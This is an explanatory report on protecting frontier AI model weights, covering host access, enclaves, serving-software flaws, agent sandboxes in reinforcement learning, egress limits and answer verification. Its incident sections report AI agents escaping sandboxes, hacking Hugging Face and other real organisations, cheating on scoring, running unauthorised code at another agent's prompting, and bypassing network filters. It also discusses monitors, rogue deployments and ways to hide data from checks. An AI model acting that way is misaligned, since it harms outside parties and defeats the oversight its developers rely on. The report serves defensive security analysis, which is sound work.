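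Habryka had the better case on the wording. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the May 2025 exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, and it does not mention staff at cloud companies. The same entry gives a second reason. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought those people were more likely to get one by tricking the live service than by theft. That is a sensible reason to worry less about a rogue cloud executive, but it does not settle whether the promise covered one.

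Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that an attack would be a serious crime against a customer, and that the damage to a company like Microsoft would far outweigh any gain. Habryka countered with the example of Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite the risk of enormous penalties. But a cloud company depends on customers trusting it with their secrets, so it has an unusually strong reason not to steal them.

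The current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer contains the disputed terms. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer lists the attackers they should stop or defines an insider. This change removes the old contradiction, along with the sentence against which Habryka could test the company. The officer responsible for the policy must review major deployment partnerships for consistency with it. For the most capable future models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to resist even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, but it does not commit to meeting that recommendation alone.

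### Keeping the host out

Physical access to a server does not automatically let someone read its memory. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented machines, so that none of its operators can get into a customer's machine or read the data on it. Amazon promises this in its service terms. Such promises are hard for outsiders to check, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge, so Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design. In 2023 NCC reported finding no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Amazon has since described similar restrictions for Mantle, the software that runs models in Bedrock.

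This is good evidence that an ordinary Amazon administrator cannot copy the weights just by logging in. It is weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a team that opens the server, because NCC reviewed the architecture and the interfaces staff use to manage the system rather than attacking the hardware in a laboratory. Its findings also don't cover Google or Microsoft. Differences between hosts could matter because a thief can choose which one to attack. In 2024 an American government review board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read officials' email.

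A stronger approach is to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, called a *trusted execution environment* or simply an enclave. The machine's own operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the hardware turns off the debugging tools that would otherwise reveal what a program is doing. The weights reach the enclave in several steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key-management system. The cloud company stores only the encrypted file.
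2. The server starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The hardware produces a signed attestation of the program in the enclave, which includes a fresh public key that the program has created.
4. The key-management system checks the signature and compares the program with the approved version. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can open it.
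5. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins answering users.

The weights have to be decrypted somewhere, because computing directly on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for large models. The protection must also extend to the accelerators, which are physically separate from the server's main processor. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected modes. In the strictest design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes them along in encrypted form. In another design, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its own enclave and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so a thief could find readable weights in either place.

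Engineers can instead attach older or simpler accelerators to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the enclave and the accelerator.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Attestation identifies the program in an enclave but does not show that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the developer and the host to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. The simplest way to confirm this is for each to build the program separately and check that the results are identical. Without such confirmation, an intruder on the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and every server would run the altered version with a valid signature.

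Control of the keys is just as important. The most convenient choice is the host's own key-management service, but the host then has both the encrypted weights and, in practice, a means of decrypting them. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also change the rules on who may decrypt. Running the key system on the developer's premises avoids this, but the developer must then build it securely and connect it to the enclaves over an outside network. RAND's standard for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires a third option, in which the enclave creates and holds the key. This is difficult with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage.

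The paper deliberately leaves out the fast links between accelerators and treats each accelerator as a separate device attached to a server. Accelerators that share a large model exchange data constantly, so a developer would have to secure those links as well. Encryption during inference also doesn't protect a forgotten backup or the unencrypted file that training produced. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that file once the encrypted version is ready, or training inside an enclave so that an unprotected copy never exists.

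Habryka took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet its recommendations. That is plausible, particularly since Jain and colleagues found that most inference runs without such hardware. But the paper he relied on sets out design principles and does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude, so the company could already have had some of these measures in place.

Physical attacks published in autumn 2025 are more troubling. In three projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, academic researchers defeated enclaves on Intel or AMD processors by attaching equipment to the server's memory. The equipment cost about $50 in the cheapest case and under $1,000 in the others. The TEE.fail researchers also obtained keys that processors use to sign attestations, and showed that the same weakness could undermine the checks on NVIDIA's protected accelerators. Intel and AMD responded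 that their products were not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

None of the researchers stole a frontier model, and an attacker in a working data centre would have to attach the equipment unnoticed. The tightest accelerator design would also keep readable weights out of the memory they attacked. But the results mean that a developer cannot treat an enclave as a substitute for guards and cameras. A forged signature is especially serious because it might lead the key-management system to send the key to an unprotected machine.

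Together, Nitro and enclaves make theft much harder for a single administrator or technician at a cloud company. They protect much less against a company whose leaders are willing to cheat, because the company designs the system, employs the guards and keeps the records of who entered the building. Habryka's claim that a model is no safer than its host is therefore too strong when the attacker is a single employee, but close to right when it is the company or a government with power over it.

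### Flaws in the serving software

Most thieves cannot get into a data centre, so they are more likely to look for a flaw in the software that answers users. This software has to accept text, images and files from strangers, and a serious flaw can let an outsider run programs on the server without help from anyone who works there.

Developers of open-source serving tools publish their flaws and repairs, which gives a partial record. These are some of the serious cases since ShellTorch in 2023:

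| Software | Kind of flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Unsafe handling of incoming data, allowing outside code to run | October 2024, version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM, with an optional add-on for sharing work between servers | The same kind | April 2025, version 0.8.5 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Escape from the barrier between programs on a shared machine | July 2025, version 1.17.8 |
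| NVIDIA Triton Inference Server | Several flaws that together allowed outside code to run | August 2025, version 25.07 |
| vLLM | Memory corruption when processing certain inputs | November 2025, version 0.11.1 |

Oligo, a security company, reported in November 2025 that several of these tools, including software from Meta and NVIDIA, shared a weakness because programmers had copied the same unsafe code from one project into another. A thief may therefore be able to use the same flaw against two different programs that serve a model.

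The leading AI developers often write their own serving software or heavily modify the public tools, so the table does not show that anyone could have broken into Claude's or ChatGPT's servers. Private software has flaws too, but outsiders hear about fewer of them. The makers of all the tools in the table released patches, but a patch protects a server only after its operator installs it. With thousands of servers at several companies, some are likely to be patched late.

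Enclaves don't solve this problem, because the flawed software may be running inside one. The enclave keeps the host out, but an outsider who takes over the approved program can read whatever the program can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that after patching the flaw, the developer must also stop the key-management system from accepting the old version. Otherwise a thief could run the old version, which still has a valid signature, and exploit the flaw.

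To reduce the number of such flaws, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component the enclave does not need. They also think one well-designed enclave program could serve many models with few changes, since it only has to load the weights and run them. This supports the view that developers can make inference safer than research. But customers want new features and faster answers, which puts commercial pressure on developers to add more code.

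### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

As of October 2026, no developer, cloud company or government has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights from a commercial serving fleet. The contractor incident of April 2026 let outsiders use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but no one has reported that they obtained its weights.

Weights have leaked after a developer handed copies to other organisations. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the people who leaked the weights already had them in usable form, so they didn't need to attack a server. The enclaves described above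 could help here, since they would let a customer run a model on its own premises without being able to read the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a careful thief would try to avoid notice and a developer that discovered the loss might have reasons to keep quiet. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but its policy lets it remove details from the public version for reasons such as security or trade secrets. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of those reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

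Developers can improve their chances of noticing a theft. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to place fake weight files in its systems, which no honest employee would have a reason to open, and to automatically monitor access to the real ones. Since May 2025 it has also limited the flow of data out of the places where it keeps weights. These measures work best on systems the developer can monitor itself. If someone reads the weights directly from a server's memory in a host's building, the developer may have to rely on the host to notice.

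## Internal use, testing and reinforcement learning on connected machines

Even a developer with no customers and no cloud partners would normally run its models on connected machines, because its own staff use those machines for their work. This internal deployment differs from training and testing mainly in that somebody relies on the output, for example by adding code to the company's programs or by using an experiment's result to decide how to build the next model. A test's answers are used only to show what the model can do. The same weights can be used for training, testing and internal deployment in the same week, sometimes on the same machines.

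Internal use, testing and reinforcement learning also need different connections. Many tests use a fixed list of problems, and engineers can run these on a machine with no network. An agent that helps with somebody's job needs most of the access that person needs, which for an AI researcher usually includes the web.

### Why an unreleased model is still connected

Keeping a model from the public limits who may use it but leaves the network as it was. Suppose an engineer asks an agent that runs on an unreleased model to fix a fault in an internal program:

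1. The request goes from the engineer's laptop, across the company network, to a server that holds the weights.
2. The model answers with a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test.
3. A different machine carries out the command. It has a copy of the company's code, and it can often download software or search the web.
4. The result returns to the server as text, the model produces the next command, and the loop continues, sometimes for hours.

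The weights stay on the server throughout. But the laptop and the second machine each connect to both the server and the internet, and the model's output determines what happens on the second machine.

Agents now do much more than fix faults. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that schedule meetings and join conversations on Slack, the company's chat system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In an April 2026 demonstration, nine agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. Use has spread beyond engineers. OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their model output through Codex, the company's coding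 agent. They regularly handle documents from strangers, any of which could contain text written to mislead an agent.

An internal agent can also have more power over the developer's systems than any customer does. Customers only exchange text with the model, but an agent that edits the company's code may be editing the software that serves the model or protects its weights.

Employees can use a model for weeks before customers can. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher rose steeply from late July 2026, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they used it for about a month before its release.

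### How much internal use there is

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents on other platforms would add to that number.

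One running copy of the weights can handle many conversations at once, so 30,000 agents need fewer than 30,000 copies. If each copy served 50 to 100 agents, an invented but reasonable range, the platform would need 300 to 600 copies. That would still give a thief many machines to target.

Every action the agents take first passes through an automatic monitor. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. This is a serious attempt to supervise agents, but it does little to prevent theft, because an intruder who reads the weights from a server's memory never submits an action to the monitor.

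A newer post compares hours instead of counting agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added up the agents' running time, including that of any helper agents they started, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio is a poor measure of productivity because an hour of running time is not equivalent to an hour of human work. It is more useful for security because it roughly indicates how long agents spend using the company's systems.

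OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, whereas in June agents still logged less effort than people. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the same figure as research output, but a count of effort can't show how much research was produced. By mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

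METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers mainly used the models as assistants, and that AI was speeding up research mostly by helping them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered both estimates very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, a developer that kept a new model from its own staff until release would give up a large advantage.

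Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. Anthropic removed from METR's published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by arguing that the details could help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public knowledge of the subject as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Still, both companies describe rapid growth, and internal copies would be hard to treat as a minor exception to an otherwise isolated system.

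### How reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

Training is easiest to isolate when it consists of one long calculation on stored text. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, works differently. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and producing an attempt is inference. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training machines send the current weights to a group of generating machines.
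2. The generating machines give the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and it makes several separate attempts.
3. If the task involves tools, the model's commands run in a *sandbox*, a confined virtual computer that should stop them affecting anything else. The results return to the model, which continues the attempt.
4. A program scores each attempt, perhaps by running tests or checking the answer against a key. Sometimes a second model does the scoring, which means still more inference.
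5. The training machines adjust the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.
6. The new weights go out to the generating machines, and the next round begins.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task. If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, then:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − average score of the group

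The standard version also divides this by the spread of the scores. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so before that division each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

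The scoring program may not check how the model got its answer. If the model copied the solution in one of the two passing attempts from a website that the sandbox should have blocked, the update makes that behaviour more likely too. A leak in the sandbox can therefore change the weights, and every later copy of the model carries the change.

The reinforcement learning loop also repeatedly sends the model's weights across the internal network. If 100 generating copies of an 865-gigabyte model need new weights after each round, each update moves 86.5 terabytes, and 1,000 rounds move 86.5 petabytes. Engineers can reduce this by compressing the updates or sending them less often. Even so, a transfer as large as the whole model would be normal inside such a cluster, so the developer would have to look for theft at the cluster's outer edge.

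The generating machines are effectively inference servers and share the weaknesses of serving software. Open-source training projects often use vLLM, one of the programs whose flaws have let outsiders attack servers. A developer may also want to put the generating machines in a different data centre from the training machines, and the weights would then regularly cross the link between the two sites. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid large transfers over such a link and require encrypted disks instead. They speculate that reinforcement learning spread over several sites might manage with one exchange of updates a day by disk, but leave open whether distributed training is feasible under their rules.

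### Which steps need the outside world

The parts of the loop that handle weights need no outside connection, and the parts that may need one do not handle weights:

| Part of the loop | Uses weights directly? | Possible outside connection | Offline substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an attempt | Yes | None | None needed |
| Running code | No | Downloads of software packages | A stored collection of packages |
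| Searching and reading the web | No | Live websites | Stored pages and a local search engine |
| Using an online service | No | The real service | An imitation of the service |
| Scoring with tests or an answer key | No | None | None needed |
| Scoring with another model | Yes, the scoring model's | Another company's model | A scoring model on the same network |
| Updating and copying the weights | Yes | None, unless the sites are far apart | Disks carried between sites |

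Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A hundred million web pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 10 terabytes, far less than the text used to train DeepSeek's larger model. It is harder to keep the stored pages up to date and to save every page that a search may need. Imitation services also take work to build and may behave more simply than the real ones.

These losses are tolerable in training because the developer chooses the tasks and can leave out those that need live information. Employees have less freedom to choose their tasks, and someone investigating a new software fault may need documentation published that morning. Reinforcement learning should therefore be easier to isolate than internal use as a whole.

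The substitutes also have to be cut off from the internet. To a program in a sandbox, a server holding a fixed collection of packages looks much like one that fetches missing packages from the internet. But the second kind of server connects the sandbox to the outside, even if it is meant only for downloading packages.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI relied on a server of the second kind. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the company's training and testing sandboxes had no internet access and gave agents no means of communicating with each other. Agents could install software from an internal package server, which could itself download packages from the internet. The sandbox was the assumed boundary, but the package server connected it indirectly to the internet.

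The boundary first failed during training. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models it did not intend to release. By 12 May an agent had left a note for others on the package server, and on 26 May an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a server outage in early July did not realise how the agents had been using it. Staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the server, but agents regained internet access on the day the rebuild was finished. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

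By then OpenAI had resumed a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they ran programs on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Most of this activity came from a model that OpenAI kept for internal research, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

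Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported its sandboxes. Staff discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role five days after that disclosure.

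Neither company thought that anyone had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that most agents had already got a correct answer by cheating but continued because they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. The program did not check this, so the later hacking did not improve their scores.

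OpenAI's account especially undermines the idea that an unreleased model is contained. The company had not given the agents in this test the safeguards it used in its public products. It later measured how often models tried to compromise its infrastructure during the same test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It estimated that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

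After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, restricted access to other weights and began to build more isolated sandboxes. It designed the new network controls so that compromising one program or server should not give access to the internet or another internal network. It also required reasoning monitors for reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some training stopped while OpenAI made these changes.

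A fixed collection of packages, with no connection behind it, would have closed this route to Hugging Face. It would not have stopped agents from leaving each other notes on the server or attacking other machines inside OpenAI, so an isolated network still needs strong barriers between its own parts.

### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September run

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure in its own tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the evaluations as misconfigured. The attacks should have stayed within the exercise, but the test machines could reach real systems on the internet. A harmful software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic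 halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The September case at OpenAI happened during a training run, less than four weeks after the company published its lessons from July. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got past network filtering on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The assumed boundary was a filter that should have blocked unapproved destinations, so the training environment must have had a working path out. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

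The three incidents had different causes. In July, agents misused a server that had a legitimate reason to be online; in Anthropic's case, the company set up its tests wrongly; and in September, a filter failed to block a connection. An air gap would have stopped the agents from reaching outside systems in all three cases, provided that staff had removed every connection. Anthropic's mistake shows that people can believe a machine is isolated when it is not, so this needs checking.

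### Agents acting outward and thieves reaching inward

No published account of these cases reports that anyone took model weights. OpenAI quarantined its research model by restricting access to its own file, and it did not do so in response to any reported theft.

In each case, an agent acted on systems outside the place where the developer meant to keep it. A thief after weights instead tries to get into the developer's systems and copy a file out. Both involve an unwanted connection, but they start on different machines. An agent's commands run in a sandbox, while the weights are on the servers that generate the model's output, so an agent that reaches the internet from its sandbox still has no copy of the weights to send.

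That separation depends on the barriers between the sandbox and the rest of the network, and those barriers failed in July. The agents' administrator access also let them reach secrets for OpenAI's cloud systems. A thief looking for weights would want the same kind of access, although these particular secrets may not have opened the weight files. The attack is weak evidence about how often thieves get weights, but stronger evidence that someone who starts in a sandbox can get much further into a laboratory's systems than its staff expect.

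Outward access could also help a thief directly. Once an agent has opened a path to the internet, an intruder already inside the network could use it to send out data. An outsider might also influence an agent by placing instructions on a page that it reads. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. A message from an outsider might work similarly, but the incident did not test that.

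The model could itself steal its weights by sending them out, or it could escape control without moving them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to remove. It expected that to change substantially within months.

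If such a deployment ran on the developer's own servers, the weights would remain secret in the ordinary sense, and an egress limit would have no outgoing transfer of weights to block. An air gap would still keep the agents from reaching outside systems, but only monitoring and internal barriers could protect the developer's own network from them.

These cases also affect the estimate of how much isolated training can achieve. The hypothetical 1% theft risk assumed that the training cluster really was isolated. If "training" includes reinforcement learning in sandboxes that rely on an online package server or a network filter, that figure could be much too low. Moving only the first phase of training behind an air gap would still leave a connection in the later phase, when the model is more capable and agents are running code.

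### Whether security duties begin before release

Some company rules already apply before release. OpenAI's new monitoring requirements depend on a model's ability and whether it uses tools, so they also cover research models that customers will never see. For Astra-class models, they cover all inference with tools. However, OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But the law does not require a particular security level or an air gap.

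The European Union's AI Act requires cybersecurity protection for the most capable general-purpose models and their infrastructure, but providers' duties apply mainly when they place a model on the market. The Act's recitals generally exclude models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that kept its best model for research might therefore avoid duties that would apply if it sold access to it.

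No federal framework in the United States requires independent assessment of the risks from internal models, according to Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR's assessment was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information. METR wants regular outside assessments of internal use across the industry, scheduled independently of public releases.

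## Limiting how much data can leave an inference cluster

A server has to send data out to answer customers, but not much. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes. The weights of DeepSeek's larger model take up 865 gigabytes, nearly 29 million times as much. A developer can use this gap by setting an *egress limit*, an enforced cap on how much data may leave a cluster in a given time. If the cap leaves just enough room for the answers, customers won't notice it, but a thief will need a long time to send out the weights.

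Most defences try to keep intruders away from the weights. An egress limit can still work after an intruder has taken over every server in the cluster, as long as the intruder does not also control the devices that enforce the limit. Those devices only have to count the data passing along a cable, which is far simpler than running a model, so engineers have a better chance of making them secure.

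### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is roughly:

T = S / (f × B)

T is the number of days, S is the size of the weights after any compression, B is the amount of data that may leave all the developer's sites per day, and f is the share of that data the thief can use to carry the weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives an example with a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. A thief who could use all of the traffic (f = 1) would need one day. If the thief could use only 0.5% of it, the theft would take far longer:

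1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days

The paper's figure of one day for the faster theft is correct only if the "1000Gb" of traffic means gigabytes, although "Gb" normally means gigabits. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, and at that rate the theft would take eight days.

Compressing the weights before sending them shortens T. RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which would cut the 200 days to 20 or less.

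A slow theft is more likely to fail because staff have more time to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 2%, an invented figure, a one-day theft succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-day theft 67% of the time and a 200-day theft less than 2% of the time. A slower theft also leaves the thief with an older model. Dean estimated that America led China by about six months, so a Chinese rival that spent 200 days on the theft might have an equally good model of its own by the end.

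### Greenblatt's proposal

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) was the first detailed public account of the idea. It describes an inner data centre that holds the weights and generates the answers, and an outer one that deals with users. The cap would apply to everything that leaves the inner data centre. Several independent devices would count the outgoing data, each reading its own copy of the signal from the optical cable. Even if all the counters failed, the cables would be too slow to carry the whole model out quickly.

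The cap can be strict only if the model generates little text over its lifetime compared with its own size. Greenblatt expected this to be true of a developer's best model. He started from the *Chinchilla* scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a given amount of computing power and suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer that ran the model on vastly more tokens than it was trained on would probably have done better to spend more on training. He therefore thought the model would process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training.

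Much of the data a model processes never has to leave the cluster. Most of the tokens are input, which the user already has. The model's private reasoning and any rejected drafts can also stay inside. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens sent out might be close to the number of parameters in the model.

He illustrated this with a hypothetical GPT-6, two years before the real one. He assumed that GPT-4 took up one terabyte and that each new generation would be ten times larger, which gave 100 terabytes for GPT-6. He then supposed that the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

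8 billion people × 100,000 tokens = 800 trillion tokens

If good compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, all these books would fit into 10 terabytes. Even a thief who controlled every bit leaving the cluster while the model wrote the books would get only a tenth of the weights.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about size. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger tested the compression on small models and got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself. Not all models have grown as Greenblatt assumed. DeepSeek's larger model is smaller than his figure for GPT-4, and even at 0.1 bits per token the books would take up 10 terabytes, more than eleven times that model's size.

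Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could be a fairly cheap way to stop anyone from taking the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses, as he did not claim to be a security expert and had spent only 30 to 50 hours on the subject. He later became somewhat less confident because developers, especially OpenAI, were moving towards smaller models that do more computation for each answer. Smaller models reduce S, and the extra computation only partly offsets this by producing reasoning that users don't need to receive.

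### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" egress limits on the places where the company keeps model weights. Anthropic described these limits as more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new security controls. At that stage, they served partly to alert security systems, which could block the transfer if an unusual amount of data started to leave. The company expected eventually to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone noticed.

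Anthropic did not publish the size of the cap, so outsiders cannot work out T. It did report that, as a side benefit, setting limits forced staff to find out what data was leaving its systems. The company also wrote that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits would help it prepare.

Anthropic's announcement has two gaps that matter for a commercial fleet. The safeguards as a whole were not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, which have the most patience for a slow theft. The controls Anthropic listed as required for outside hosts also include audit logs and protection against insiders but not egress limits, though the hosts may well have them anyway.

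*So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026) is a talk about how Anthropic protects the clusters that train and run its models. Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security at the company, gave it at a San Francisco security conference in March 2026. According to an AI-written summary, Anthropic found a true air gap impractical because its researchers work remotely. The system instead relies on the weights being several terabytes in size while legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second. It is meant to work even if the company cannot trust its own computing machines.

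A cap of one megabyte per second allows 86 gigabytes a day, so a thief using all of that traffic would need 35 days to take a three-terabyte model. A cap of ten megabytes per second would reduce that to three and a half days. These delays are useful if staff are watching closely, but a patient thief could wait that long. The reason for rejecting an air gap is specific to how Anthropic works, and a laboratory whose researchers all worked on site would find isolation easier.

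### Checking that the model wrote the answers

A cap limits B. To reduce f as well, the developer has to stop an intruder from sending stolen data out in the answers. The 2025 paper on verifying inference proposes checking whether each answer is what the model would have written.

This is possible because a model's apparent randomness is repeatable. For each position in a text, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and software then picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and get almost the same answer. The proposed system uses this in four steps:

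1. A gateway between the inference servers and the users records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server chooses a random sample of answers, which an intruder on the inference servers cannot predict.
3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model and scores how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. If too many tokens look implausible, staff can investigate, or the gateway can slow down or hold back the answers.

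The match is not perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In about 2% of positions, these differences can change which token the software picks. An intruder could exploit that uncertainty, so the check cannot reduce f to zero.

Checking answers takes much less compute than generating them. The verification server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The server also needs to check only a small sample. A fleet that sends a terabyte of text a day, at two kilobytes per answer, sends 500 million answers. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 answers, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 of those.

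The researchers tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of the answers, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. This worst-case figure assumes that the intruder could make full use of every alternative the check would accept.

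*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* is less clear about false alarms. It gives the rate as below 0.01 in one place and as 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference. If the rate is per token, the higher figure would mean up to five false flags in a 500-token answer, and the lower would mean a false flag in about one such answer in 20. The calculations assume that the intruder can't alter the records, doesn't control the verification server and has no other way to send data out. A developer would have to protect the verification server especially well, since it holds another copy of the weights.

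### How long a patient thief can go unnoticed

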